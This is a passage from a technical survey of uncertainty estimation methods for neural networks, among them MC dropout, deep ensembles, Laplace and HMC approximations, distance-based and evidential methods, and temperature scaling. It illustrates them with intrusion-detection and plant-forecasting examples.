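The method has a Bayesian justification. Bayesian statistics represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data as a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the network's possible weights. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The approximating distribution is over networks with random columns of weights set to zero, and training brings it as close to the posterior as its form allows. Under this interpretation,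 each pass samples one plausible network, and the spread of the outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty.

### Does dropout's spread measure what the network does not know?

A simplified network shows why many researchers doubt this reading. Let the output f be the sum of 100 equal contributions. Dropout removes each with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. The standard deviation of the output is then

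f × √(p / (100 × (1 − p)))

For a predicted level of 2 m, this is 6.7 cm at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 10 cm at a rate of 0.2. For a level of 4 m at a rate of 0.1, it is 13 cm. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. Real networks are more complicated, but *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) reports the same dependence on the dropout rate and the predicted value, from both theory and experiments.

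Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that dropout's uncertainty estimate can fail to shrink as data accumulate. If the loss is an average over the records plus a fixed penalty on large weights, duplicating the whole dataset changes neither the best weights nor the spread of the predictions. The estimated uncertainty is therefore the same whether the network has seen each observation once or a thousand times, although a thousand consistent observations should leave much less doubt. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), tested MC dropout on cases with a known exact answer and found that it assigned zero probability to the true model.

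In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted models to a known curve after removing all the training points from the middle of its range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout gave intervals of nearly constant width everywhere. In a plant, such a forecaster would be about as certain about a tank level it had never encountered as about a routine one. The networks were small and had a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to reject the method outright.

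Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept part of the criticism. They note that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can narrow the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They instead learn a separate rate for each layer during training. They add a loss term that pushes the rates towards 0.5 and has less influence as the number of training records grows. Ordinary backpropagation cannot adjust the rate of a random on/off switch, so they replace the switch with a smooth approximation.

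They tested this on data from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, epistemic uncertainty fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation but object that nothing guarantees how fast it improves.

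Poor tuning accounts for some of the bad results. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2018) found that earlier comparisons had stopped training too soon, and that MC dropout did substantially better after full training and tuning. The need for tuning is also a drawback. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a dropout rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but did badly on ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05.

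Learned dropout rates address the objection about the total amount of data better than the one about gaps in the data. Each layer applies the same rate to every input, so the interval may not widen at an unfamiliar tank level. An engineer can check this by withholding one operating range from training, such as all levels below 2 m, and measuring whether the interval widens there.

### Training cost, memory and speed

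| | Deep ensemble with M members | MC dropout with T passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | M full runs, in parallel if hardware allows | One run, plus a search for the dropout rate unless training learns it |
| Memory for weights | M copies | One copy |
| Computation per prediction | M passes | T passes |
| Use with an existing network | Requires further training runs | Possible if the network was trained with dropout |

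MC dropout needs less training computation and memory than an ensemble, but often not less computation per prediction. In a large benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ten ensemble members but 128 dropout passes on photographs and advertising data, so dropout needed almost 13 times as much computation per prediction. They could have used fewer passes, since gains diminished beyond about five ensemble members or dropout passes.

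If a plant computer needs 4 ms for one pass and must respond within a 50 ms control cycle, it has time to run five ensemble members one after another (20 ms) or ten dropout passes (40 ms), but not thirty (120 ms). Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, but this requires spare parallel hardware, which a small industrial controller may not have.

Memory matters less for small networks. A network with one million four-byte weights takes 4 MB, so five members take 20 MB. For larger models, *UNCERTAINTY-WIZARD* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes software that keeps the members on disk and loads each one when needed. This would suit an overnight review of logs better than a control loop. Speed is also rarely an obstacle when classifying flows. A million flows a day is about 12 a second on average, or 60 passes a second for five members, although traffic comes in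 bursts.

Several variants try to keep the benefits of an ensemble at a lower cost. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes three of them:

- *BatchEnsemble* stores one shared set of weights and a small adjustment for each member. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared part has a million weights and each member adds only 2,000 numbers.
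- *Masked ensembles* switch off fixed selections of units, one selection per member, where dropout draws new ones each time.
- *Packed ensembles* run several members side by side within one network.

The evidence on BatchEnsemble is mixed. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that it performed worse than a deep ensemble on photographs, while *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that it matched or outperformed one on tabular data, even under distribution shift. Flow records and sensor logs are more like tabular data than photographs, so BatchEnsemble is worth testing where memory is limited.

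Ensembles whose members share every layer except the last need even less computation, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) considers them for small devices. Applying dropout only at the last layer also saves computation, but in the benchmark from Ovadia and colleagues it did worse than an ordinary single network on shifted photographs.

*Distillation* trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's output. In *DUDES*, Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023) trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and to predict how much ten ensemble members would disagree about the labels. The network needed only one pass, and its average uncertainty was within 0.03 of the ensemble's for 17 of 19 kinds of object. But that uncertainty is itself a network's prediction, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as any other.

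### Behaviour when the data shift

Ovadia and colleagues compared the methods on photographs, text, advertising clicks and DNA sequences, and shifted the inputs by increasing amounts. For the photographs they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, at five strengths.

The table gives the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Each value is the upper quartile across the shifted versions of a dataset, so a quarter of the versions had a larger error.

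| Dataset | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertising clicks | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on normal data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures. The exception in the table matters for intrusion detection because it comes from the advertising records, which have 13 numerical and 26 categorical fields and are the closest of these datasets to network flows. On those records, ensembles had the lowest squared error in their probabilities at most levels of shift, but dropout had lower error than ensembles once the researchers had replaced more than 60% of the category values at random.

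The DNA test is closest to the problem of a new attack type. The networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

More recent comparisons mostly agree, with important exceptions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* also ranks deep ensembles first on normal, distorted and unfamiliar photographs. In the same tests, MC dropout's calibration error rose from 0.021 on normal photographs to 0.251 on the most distorted ones. *Improving Data Curation of Software Vulnerability Patches through Uncertainty Quantification* (Chen, Zhao and Damevski, 2024) compares the methods on software security fixes of varying quality. Chen and colleagues preferred an ensemble whose members also estimate the noise for each input, and found a single network's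 confidence insufficient.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the opposite result for simulated car bumpers. A ten-member ensemble had a smaller average error than MC dropout with learned rates (2.89% against 4.50%), but the ensemble's intervals were far too narrow. The dropout intervals contained all the true values, which suggests that they were wider than necessary. The designs varied in only two dimensions, and the paper suggests that more variety might have made the ensemble members differ more.

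*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) gives a possible explanation. It measured how well each method's variance ranked the predictions by their error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Under a strong shift, a five-member ensemble scored 0.83 and MC dropout scored 0.45. Under moderate and mild shifts, the ensemble scored only 0.04, while dropout scored 0.21 and 0.42 respectively. The ensemble's members had probably learned nearly the same function wherever data were plentiful, so their small differences did not indicate error. A slowly drifting level sensor could cause a mild shift like this.

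The network's design can affect uncertainty estimates more than the sampling method does. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares dropout with stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random, in networks that locate objects in pictures. The two methods behaved almost identically when the input data shifted, but results differed between networks. When the pictures changed from photographs to tattoos, one network's average entropy almost doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57, while another's barely rose even though it lost 69% of its detection score.

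### Larger networks and shrinking disagreement

Disagreement between ensemble members also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers, sorted them into groups and treated the average of each group as one member. The larger the groups, the less their averages disagreed about unfamiliar images, because averaging reduces scatter. If the level forecasts of single networks scatter by 4 cm, averages of 16 independent networks scatter by 1 cm, even though the training data are the same.

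Kirsch found a similar decline when widening single networks, even though their accuracy stayed the same. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many parts of itself, as an ensemble averages over its members, but other explanations could also fit the results. Disagreement still separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better in the wider networks, so it can remain useful for ranking inputs even when its absolute values shrink. An engineer who replaces an ensemble's members with larger networks must set a new disagreement threshold, because disagreement may no longer reach the old one and no cases would go to an analyst.

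Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything that a better single network would lack. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less certain on its own. For images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly the same whether the images were normal or shifted. A single wider network also matched an ensemble of four smaller ones in the squared error of its probabilities.

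Ovadia and colleagues had found the opposite. They doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, and saw no improvement under medium or strong shift. The results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues found that performance on shifted data closely follows performance on normal data for both single networks and ensembles. A larger network should then match an ensemble on shifted data only if its extra size makes it equally good on normal data, which is not guaranteed when training data are scarce.

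Abe and colleagues tested new or distorted pictures of familiar classes, so their result does not show that a single network can recognise a new class.

### Choosing between them

A deep ensemble of five is a better starting point than MC dropout when the site has the resources to train five models and store their weights. It has a stronger record under large shifts in the data, needs little tuning and, in forecasting, gives separate estimates of noise and of disagreement between the models. It also always returns the same answer for the same input, which makes incidents easier to reconstruct. MC dropout does this only if the engineer fixes or records the random selections.

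MC dropout makes most sense when a network trained with dropout is already in service, or when retraining and memory are the main constraints. Learning the dropout rates is preferable to copying a rate from another project. If the prediction must also signal novel inputs, both ensembles and dropout networks should undergo the test with a withheld operating range before deployment.

For ranking alerts, one larger network may be enough. Weiss and Tonella note cases in which a single pass through a network detected wrong predictions better than either ensembles or dropout.

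## Bayesian approximations and estimates from a single pass

Ensembles and dropout average the outputs of a few networks. Bayesian statistics defines an ideal version of that average, which covers every possible setting of the weights and gives each setting a share according to how plausible it is after training. For an input x, training data D and weights w, this *predictive distribution* is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

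A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from different settings of its weights, with each setting counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their predicted probabilities that a network flow is an attack were 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. The network would predict an attack probability of 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.18. Half of that comes from the least probable setting, which a single trained network would leave out.

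The posterior p(w | D) is proportional to p(D | w) × p(w). The first factor measures how well the weights fit the data, and the second, the *prior*, is the plausibility of the weights before any data are seen. Dividing the product by its integral over all weights gives the posterior. Neither this integral nor the predictive integral has a closed form, because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights. Numerical summation is also infeasible, since a grid with ten values for each of 1,000 weights has 10^1000 points. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the usual approximations into optimization methods and sampling methods.

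### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and makes q as close to the posterior as it can:

1. Give each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in place of a single value.
2. At each training step, draw random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and set w = μ + σε.
3. Adjust every μ and σ to increase the *evidence lower bound*, E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)).
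4. To predict, draw several sets of weights from q, run the network with each, and combine the outputs as for an ensemble.

The first term of the bound is the average fit to the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per weight, which is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1. A weight that the data do not constrain therefore keeps its prior uncertainty.

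The typical failure comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose a forecaster reads two level sensors on the same tank, and the sensors nearly always agree. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but only weakly constrain how it is split between them. Let each weight have a posterior standard deviation s, with a correlation of −0.9. If one sensor drifts up by one unit and the other down by one, the change in the forecast has a variance of 3.8s². The best-fitting independent Gaussians give only 0.38s², so when the sensors disagree in this way, the reported standard deviation of the change is about a third of the correct one.

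Variational inference stores two numbers per weight and needs several passes per prediction. It suits a device with memory for two copies of a network but not five, if the network can be retrained.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained:

1. Take the trained weights w\*, which minimise the loss L(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w). Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights has this form.
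2. Compute the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w\*.
3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean w\* and covariance H⁻¹.

Where the loss rises steeply around w\*, only a narrow range of weights fits the data, and the Gaussian is narrow too.

For a million weights, H has 10^12 entries, or about 4 terabytes. Engineers therefore often apply the method to the last layer only. With 100 hidden features and one output, H has 10,000 entries. The variance of a forecast is then

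σ² + h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x)

where σ² is the sensor noise and h(x) holds the hidden features for the input. Take a single feature that equals 1 in all 100 training records, with noise of 3 cm. Ignoring the prior, the last-layer weight has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3 cm per unit of the feature. A new input with the same feature value has a total standard deviation of 3.01 cm, but one with a value of 10 has 4.24 cm. Four times as many records would halve the 0.3 cm. The formula thus responds to both the amount of data and the distance from it, which MC dropout with a fixed rate does not.

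A forecaster needs only one pass and one small matrix product, so the method suits a plant that cannot retrain its model but still has the training data. The method is limited because H describes only the region around one solution. A last-layer version also ignores uncertainty in the hidden features, so the variance stays small if the network maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Langevin dynamics

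Sampling methods draw sets of weights from the posterior and average their predictions. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape whose low points are the most plausible weights:

1. Give the particle a random momentum v.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set each time.
3. Compare the energy E = −ln[p(D | w) p(w)] + ½|v|² at the start and the end, and accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)). Otherwise keep the old ones.
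4. Store the weights and repeat.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not require computing the intractable integral, because that integral cancels in the energy difference. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior.

Sampling a neural network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes a very long time. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the computation over 512 specialised processors. They recommend simulating each path for a length of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. With α = 0.1 and steps of 0.00001, one sample takes about 15,700 passes through the training data. Larger steps need fewer passes but make the simulation less accurate. When they raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5%.

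*Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* is a cheaper relative. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. For a step size η and a random batch of n out of N records, each update is

w ← w + (η/2) × [∇ ln p(w) + (N/n) × Σ ∇ ln p(y | x, w)] + noise with variance η

After an initial period of training, the engineer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and uses the copies like ensemble members. Training takes about as much computation as usual, but the result is biased because, as Izmailov and colleagues explain, the method skips the accept-or-reject step and the random choice of batches adds its own noise.

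In a comparison that used HMC as the reference for methods that need less computation, deep ensembles came about as close to HMC as standard Langevin dynamics did, and closer than standard variational inference. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable Bayesian approximation, although it wasn't designed as one. HMC suits small networks and offline work, such as estimating the parameters of a physical equation from sparse, noisy measurements, the task in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021). Langevin dynamics suits a site that has enough computing time for one long training run and several passes per prediction.

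### Bayesian networks under distribution shift

A more exact posterior does not guarantee better predictions on shifted data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested a Bayesian neural network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on normal photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

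They trace the failure to inputs that carry no information during training. Suppose a protocol flag is zero in every recorded flow. The weight on that flag never affects the fit, so its posterior equals its prior, and each HMC sample contains a random value for it. When the flag first becomes one, it adds random amounts to the network's output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes that weight to zero, so the network ignores the flag. The same failure occurs with any fixed linear relationship between inputs during training, such as two sensors that always agree, if the relationship later breaks. A prior with little variance in those directions improved the results.

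Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the estimate is used for. Random contributions spoil the classification of a flow that has changed harmlessly, but they also make the samples disagree, which helps detect novel inputs. The earlier HMC study found both good detection of unfamiliar inputs and poor accuracy under shift. A flag that never varied in training is better handled outside the network, by a plain rule that raises an alert when the flag changes.

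Another limitation of ordinary Bayesian neural networks is that the posterior over the weights stays the same whatever input arrives. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) makes the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. A small auxiliary network compares the new input's features with the average features of the training data and outputs a Gaussian for each last-layer weight. It learns from many small random subsamples of the training data, some of which over-represent particular conditions by chance.

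In a synthetic test with no training data in the middle of the range, the method gave its highest uncertainty estimates in the gap, whereas two distance-based competitors gave higher estimates at the well-covered edges. It also had the highest accuracy in six image tests. The main results on real data measure accuracy and average error, but not how good the uncertainty estimates are. The basic form of the mathematical guarantee assumes that new inputs stay within the range of the training data, and a new type of attack may fall outside it.

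### Distance in the hidden features

If a pass takes 4 ms and a control cycle lasts 5 ms, an embedded controller cannot run a second pass. Distance-based methods get a novelty signal from the hidden features that the network computes anyway:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the features z from the last hidden layer.
2. Compute the mean μ of the features for each class, and their covariance matrix Σ.
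3. For a new input, compute the *Mahalanobis distance* to each class, D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)], and keep the smallest.
4. Raise the uncertainty as D grows, or pass the case on when D exceeds a threshold set on held-out normal data.

The covariance matrix accounts for which features normally vary together. Suppose two features track a pump's power and flow, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 2 above average, D is 2.1. If power is 2 above and flow is 2 below, as with a blocked pipe, D is 8.9, although the Euclidean distance from the mean is the same in both cases. For 64 features, the calculation takes roughly 4,000 multiplications per class, which even a small controller can usually manage.

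The main weakness is *feature collapse*, described earlier, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same hidden features as a familiar one, so no calculation on those features can tell the two apart.

*Spectral normalisation* is the usual remedy. It scales down each layer's weight matrix to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction f(x) to its input x, this limit also prevents collapse. If f changes by at most half the distance between two inputs, the block's outputs remain at least half as far apart as its inputs. A *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) combines this constraint with an output layer whose variance grows with distance from the training features.

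Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets. They kept the real inputs but generated the outputs from random functions with known noise, which let them calculate the correct uncertainties. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) was one of the two best methods. Its epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values, compared with 0.38 for a similar design without spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation also added about 0.1 to the correlation for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, including Laplace, but made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

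In the same study, researchers trained networks on data on white wines and then tested them on red wines as well. Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, distance fell to 0.54, close to guessing, and SNGP to 0.55, while a deep ensemble scored 0.67. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine scored 0.95, so the data did contain a difference between them. Relying on distance alone is therefore risky, because an attack script that keeps every traffic statistic within its usual range could escape a distance check in the same way.

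### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. For each of K classes, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k. The distribution's parameters are α_k = e_k + 1, and S is their sum. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, and the *vacuity*, K/S, measures epistemic uncertainty.

| Evidence for benign, port scan, denial of service | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
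|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

The last two rows would look identical in a softmax output, but in principle the evidence separates an ambiguous flow from an unfamiliar one in a single pass. A common training loss is

−E[ln p_y] + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The first part is the average cross-entropy for the true class y, and the second penalises evidence in general, with a weight λ that the developer chooses.

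Several theoretical papers argue that this training cannot produce reliable estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that minimising the proposed losses does not lead a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. If 70 out of 100 similar flows are benign, the labels can confirm a probability of 0.7, but not how sure the network should be of it. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the argument, concluding that no loss seems to encourage faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty the way cross-entropy does for class probabilities, so learning it requires a prior.

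Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that evidential deep learning gives relative, not absolute, measures of epistemic uncertainty. According to the summary of their theorems in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), with λ set to zero, a common classification loss is minimized when the distribution shrinks to a single point, which means no epistemic uncertainty.

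Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the vacuity for positive λ. A sufficiently flexible network at the minimum of the loss above has a vacuity of K/(K + 1/λ) for every input from the training distribution, regardless of the number of records. With three classes, this is 0.23 at λ = 0.1 and 0.03 at λ = 0.01, so the developer in effect sets the uncertainty for these inputs by choosing λ. The loss does not determine the evidence for inputs outside that distribution, so the vacuity of a new attack depends on how the network extrapolates.

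Benchmarks mostly support this. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet photographs. Two evidential designs were worse than an ordinary network at choosing which predictions to reject, and they were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. In the wine test, an evidential network scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

A relative score can still be useful. Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (*From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, 2026) used a network that recognises human activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. They compared the evidential uncertainty of each prediction with that of training samples assigned to the same activity. Across eleven datasets with a different room, person, session or receiver position, the score detected 82.5% of shifted samples and rejected 5.2% of normal ones. Detection varied widely between receiver positions,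 so a good average does not guarantee good detection at a particular installation.

### The 2026 repairs

Carlotti and colleagues replace the learned evidence with an estimate of how many training records resemble the input:

e_k = n × density(x) × p(class k | x)

A separate model estimates the density of the inputs or their hidden features, and an ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities. For example, the classifier might give "benign" a probability of 0.98 among three classes. If n × density is 500, where n is the number of training records, the final probability is (1 + 490)/503 = 0.98. If n × density is only 0.5, the final probability falls to (1 + 0.49)/3.5 = 0.43, because few training records resemble the input. The classifier need not be a neural network, so a site could add the density model to an existing random forest.

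The method had an AUROC of 0.966 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, against 0.963 for a deep ensemble and 0.752 for the original evidential method. On a harder astronomical dataset it scored 0.68 and the ensemble 0.74. When Carlotti and colleagues removed the density estimate, its AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. The novelty signal therefore comes entirely from the density, and the method shares the weaknesses of distance-based methods, including feature collapse. The density also depends on the units of the features, so the engineer has to choose a scale for the "count" and check it on held-out data.

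In *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026), the network learns a signal of how familiar an input is. This signal controls a gate that adjusts the class probabilities, and several evidential outputs share the rest of the network. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.951, compared with 0.893 for an earlier method that uses a fixed density. But the full version was also trained on synthetic outliers, and the competing methods were not. Mohammed and colleagues observed that the gate learned to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but the design does not force it to, so a fixed density is easier to defend in a safety case.

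*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes a system that outputs a set or range of probability distributions. The system abstains when the total uncertainty is too high and reports whether the excess is aleatoric or epistemic. It builds on the posterior network, a density-based evidential design that was one of the two that did poorly in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, so it needs testing on a site's own data before anyone relies on those reports.

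### Can the two uncertainties be separated in practice?

Critics point out that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. In experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, the two estimates from one tree-based method ranked the inputs identically. The rank correlation between the estimates was 0.50 for MC dropout and 0.36 for a deep ensemble.

Some correlation is correct, however, because a model learns less from noisier data, so epistemic uncertainty should rise with the noise. For example, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.2 cm when the sensor noise is 2 cm, and 0.4 cm when it is 4 cm. Part of the dispute is about how to define epistemic uncertainty. When it was defined as the spread of functions that fit the data, the correct values in the experiments had a correlation of 0.42, and the ensemble's estimates were not too entangled. They were somewhat too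 entangled under a broader definition that also includes the network's systematic error, which disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal.

By contrast, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a clean separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors, and its aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between human annotators, though the second result appeared only in datasets that recorded such disagreement. A security team that wanted the same separation would probably need several analysts to label the same alerts.

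It is hard to test how well a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because real data do not come with a correct epistemic value. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* checks whether the epistemic estimate rises where training data are sparse. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and measures how much the epistemic estimate rises for each percentage increase in the aleatoric one. An engineer can run either test, but even a perfect method should show a small rise in the epistemic estimate in the second.

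Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may not improve decisions, even when the separation is good. Hofman and colleagues tested uncertainty measures for choosing which records to label next, the task for which epistemic uncertainty seems best suited. On two tabular datasets, total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty, and most methods did no better than random choice. The best rule picked the records for which one network's two highest class probabilities were closest. Operators should compare ensemble disagreement with this simpler rule before using it to choose flows for labelling.

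Total uncertainty is the safer default for deciding when to abstain. A separate novelty signal can flag unfamiliar inputs, and the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is best treated as a hint about what to investigate.

### Choosing a method

The table gives starting points. It omits standard evidential networks because a distance check on an ordinary network is a better-founded way to detect novel inputs and takes a similar amount of computation.

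| Time per prediction | Retraining allowed? | Must spot novel inputs? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | No | No | Existing softmax score or predicted variance, corrected with held-out data |
| One pass | No | Yes | Mahalanobis distance on the existing features; for a forecaster, also last-layer Laplace |
| One pass | Yes | No | One well-tuned network, with a predicted variance if it forecasts |
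| One pass | Yes | Yes | SNGP, or spectral normalisation with a distance check |
| Several passes | No | No | MC dropout if the network was trained with it, otherwise Laplace |
| Several passes | No | Yes | The same, plus a distance check |
| Several passes | Yes | No | Deep ensemble, or variational inference if memory is short |
| Several passes | Yes | Yes | Deep ensemble plus a distance check |
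| Hours, offline | Yes | Either | HMC on a small network, as a reference for the faster methods |

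## Correcting the estimates with held-out data

None of the methods described so far guarantees that events given a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time. Engineers can bring the estimates closer to the observed frequencies with a *calibration set*, labelled data that they keep out of training. They run the trained network on this data, compare its estimates with the outcomes, and adjust the estimates accordingly. The network's weights don't change, so this also works with a purchased model.

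The calibration cases have to be new to the network because it does better on examples it has already seen. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a correction fitted to the training data pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

### Overconfident and underconfident networks

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. The neural networks were well calibrated before correction, and correcting them made their probabilities slightly worse.

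The modern concern with overconfidence began with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older five-layer design. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

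Later studies of newer designs found a different pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports no general trend towards worse calibration in recent or more accurate image networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that three newer image networks were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, because it was right more often than its confidence implied.

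Most of this evidence comes from photographs. The 2005 datasets, with 14 to 200 attributes per record, are closer to network flows, but the neural networks were small and were trained on only 4,000 cases. An engineer therefore can't assume that a flow classifier is overconfident, and has to measure whether its confidence is too high or too low.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax:

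p(class k) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

A value of T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. For the flow with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the uncorrected probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. T = 2 changes them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and T = 0.5 changes them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set, which takes a fraction of a second.

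Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number T, reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%. It also works on a product that outputs only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by T.

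Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of alerts by probability and leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a misplaced boundary between attack and benign. With three or more classes, the ranking can change.

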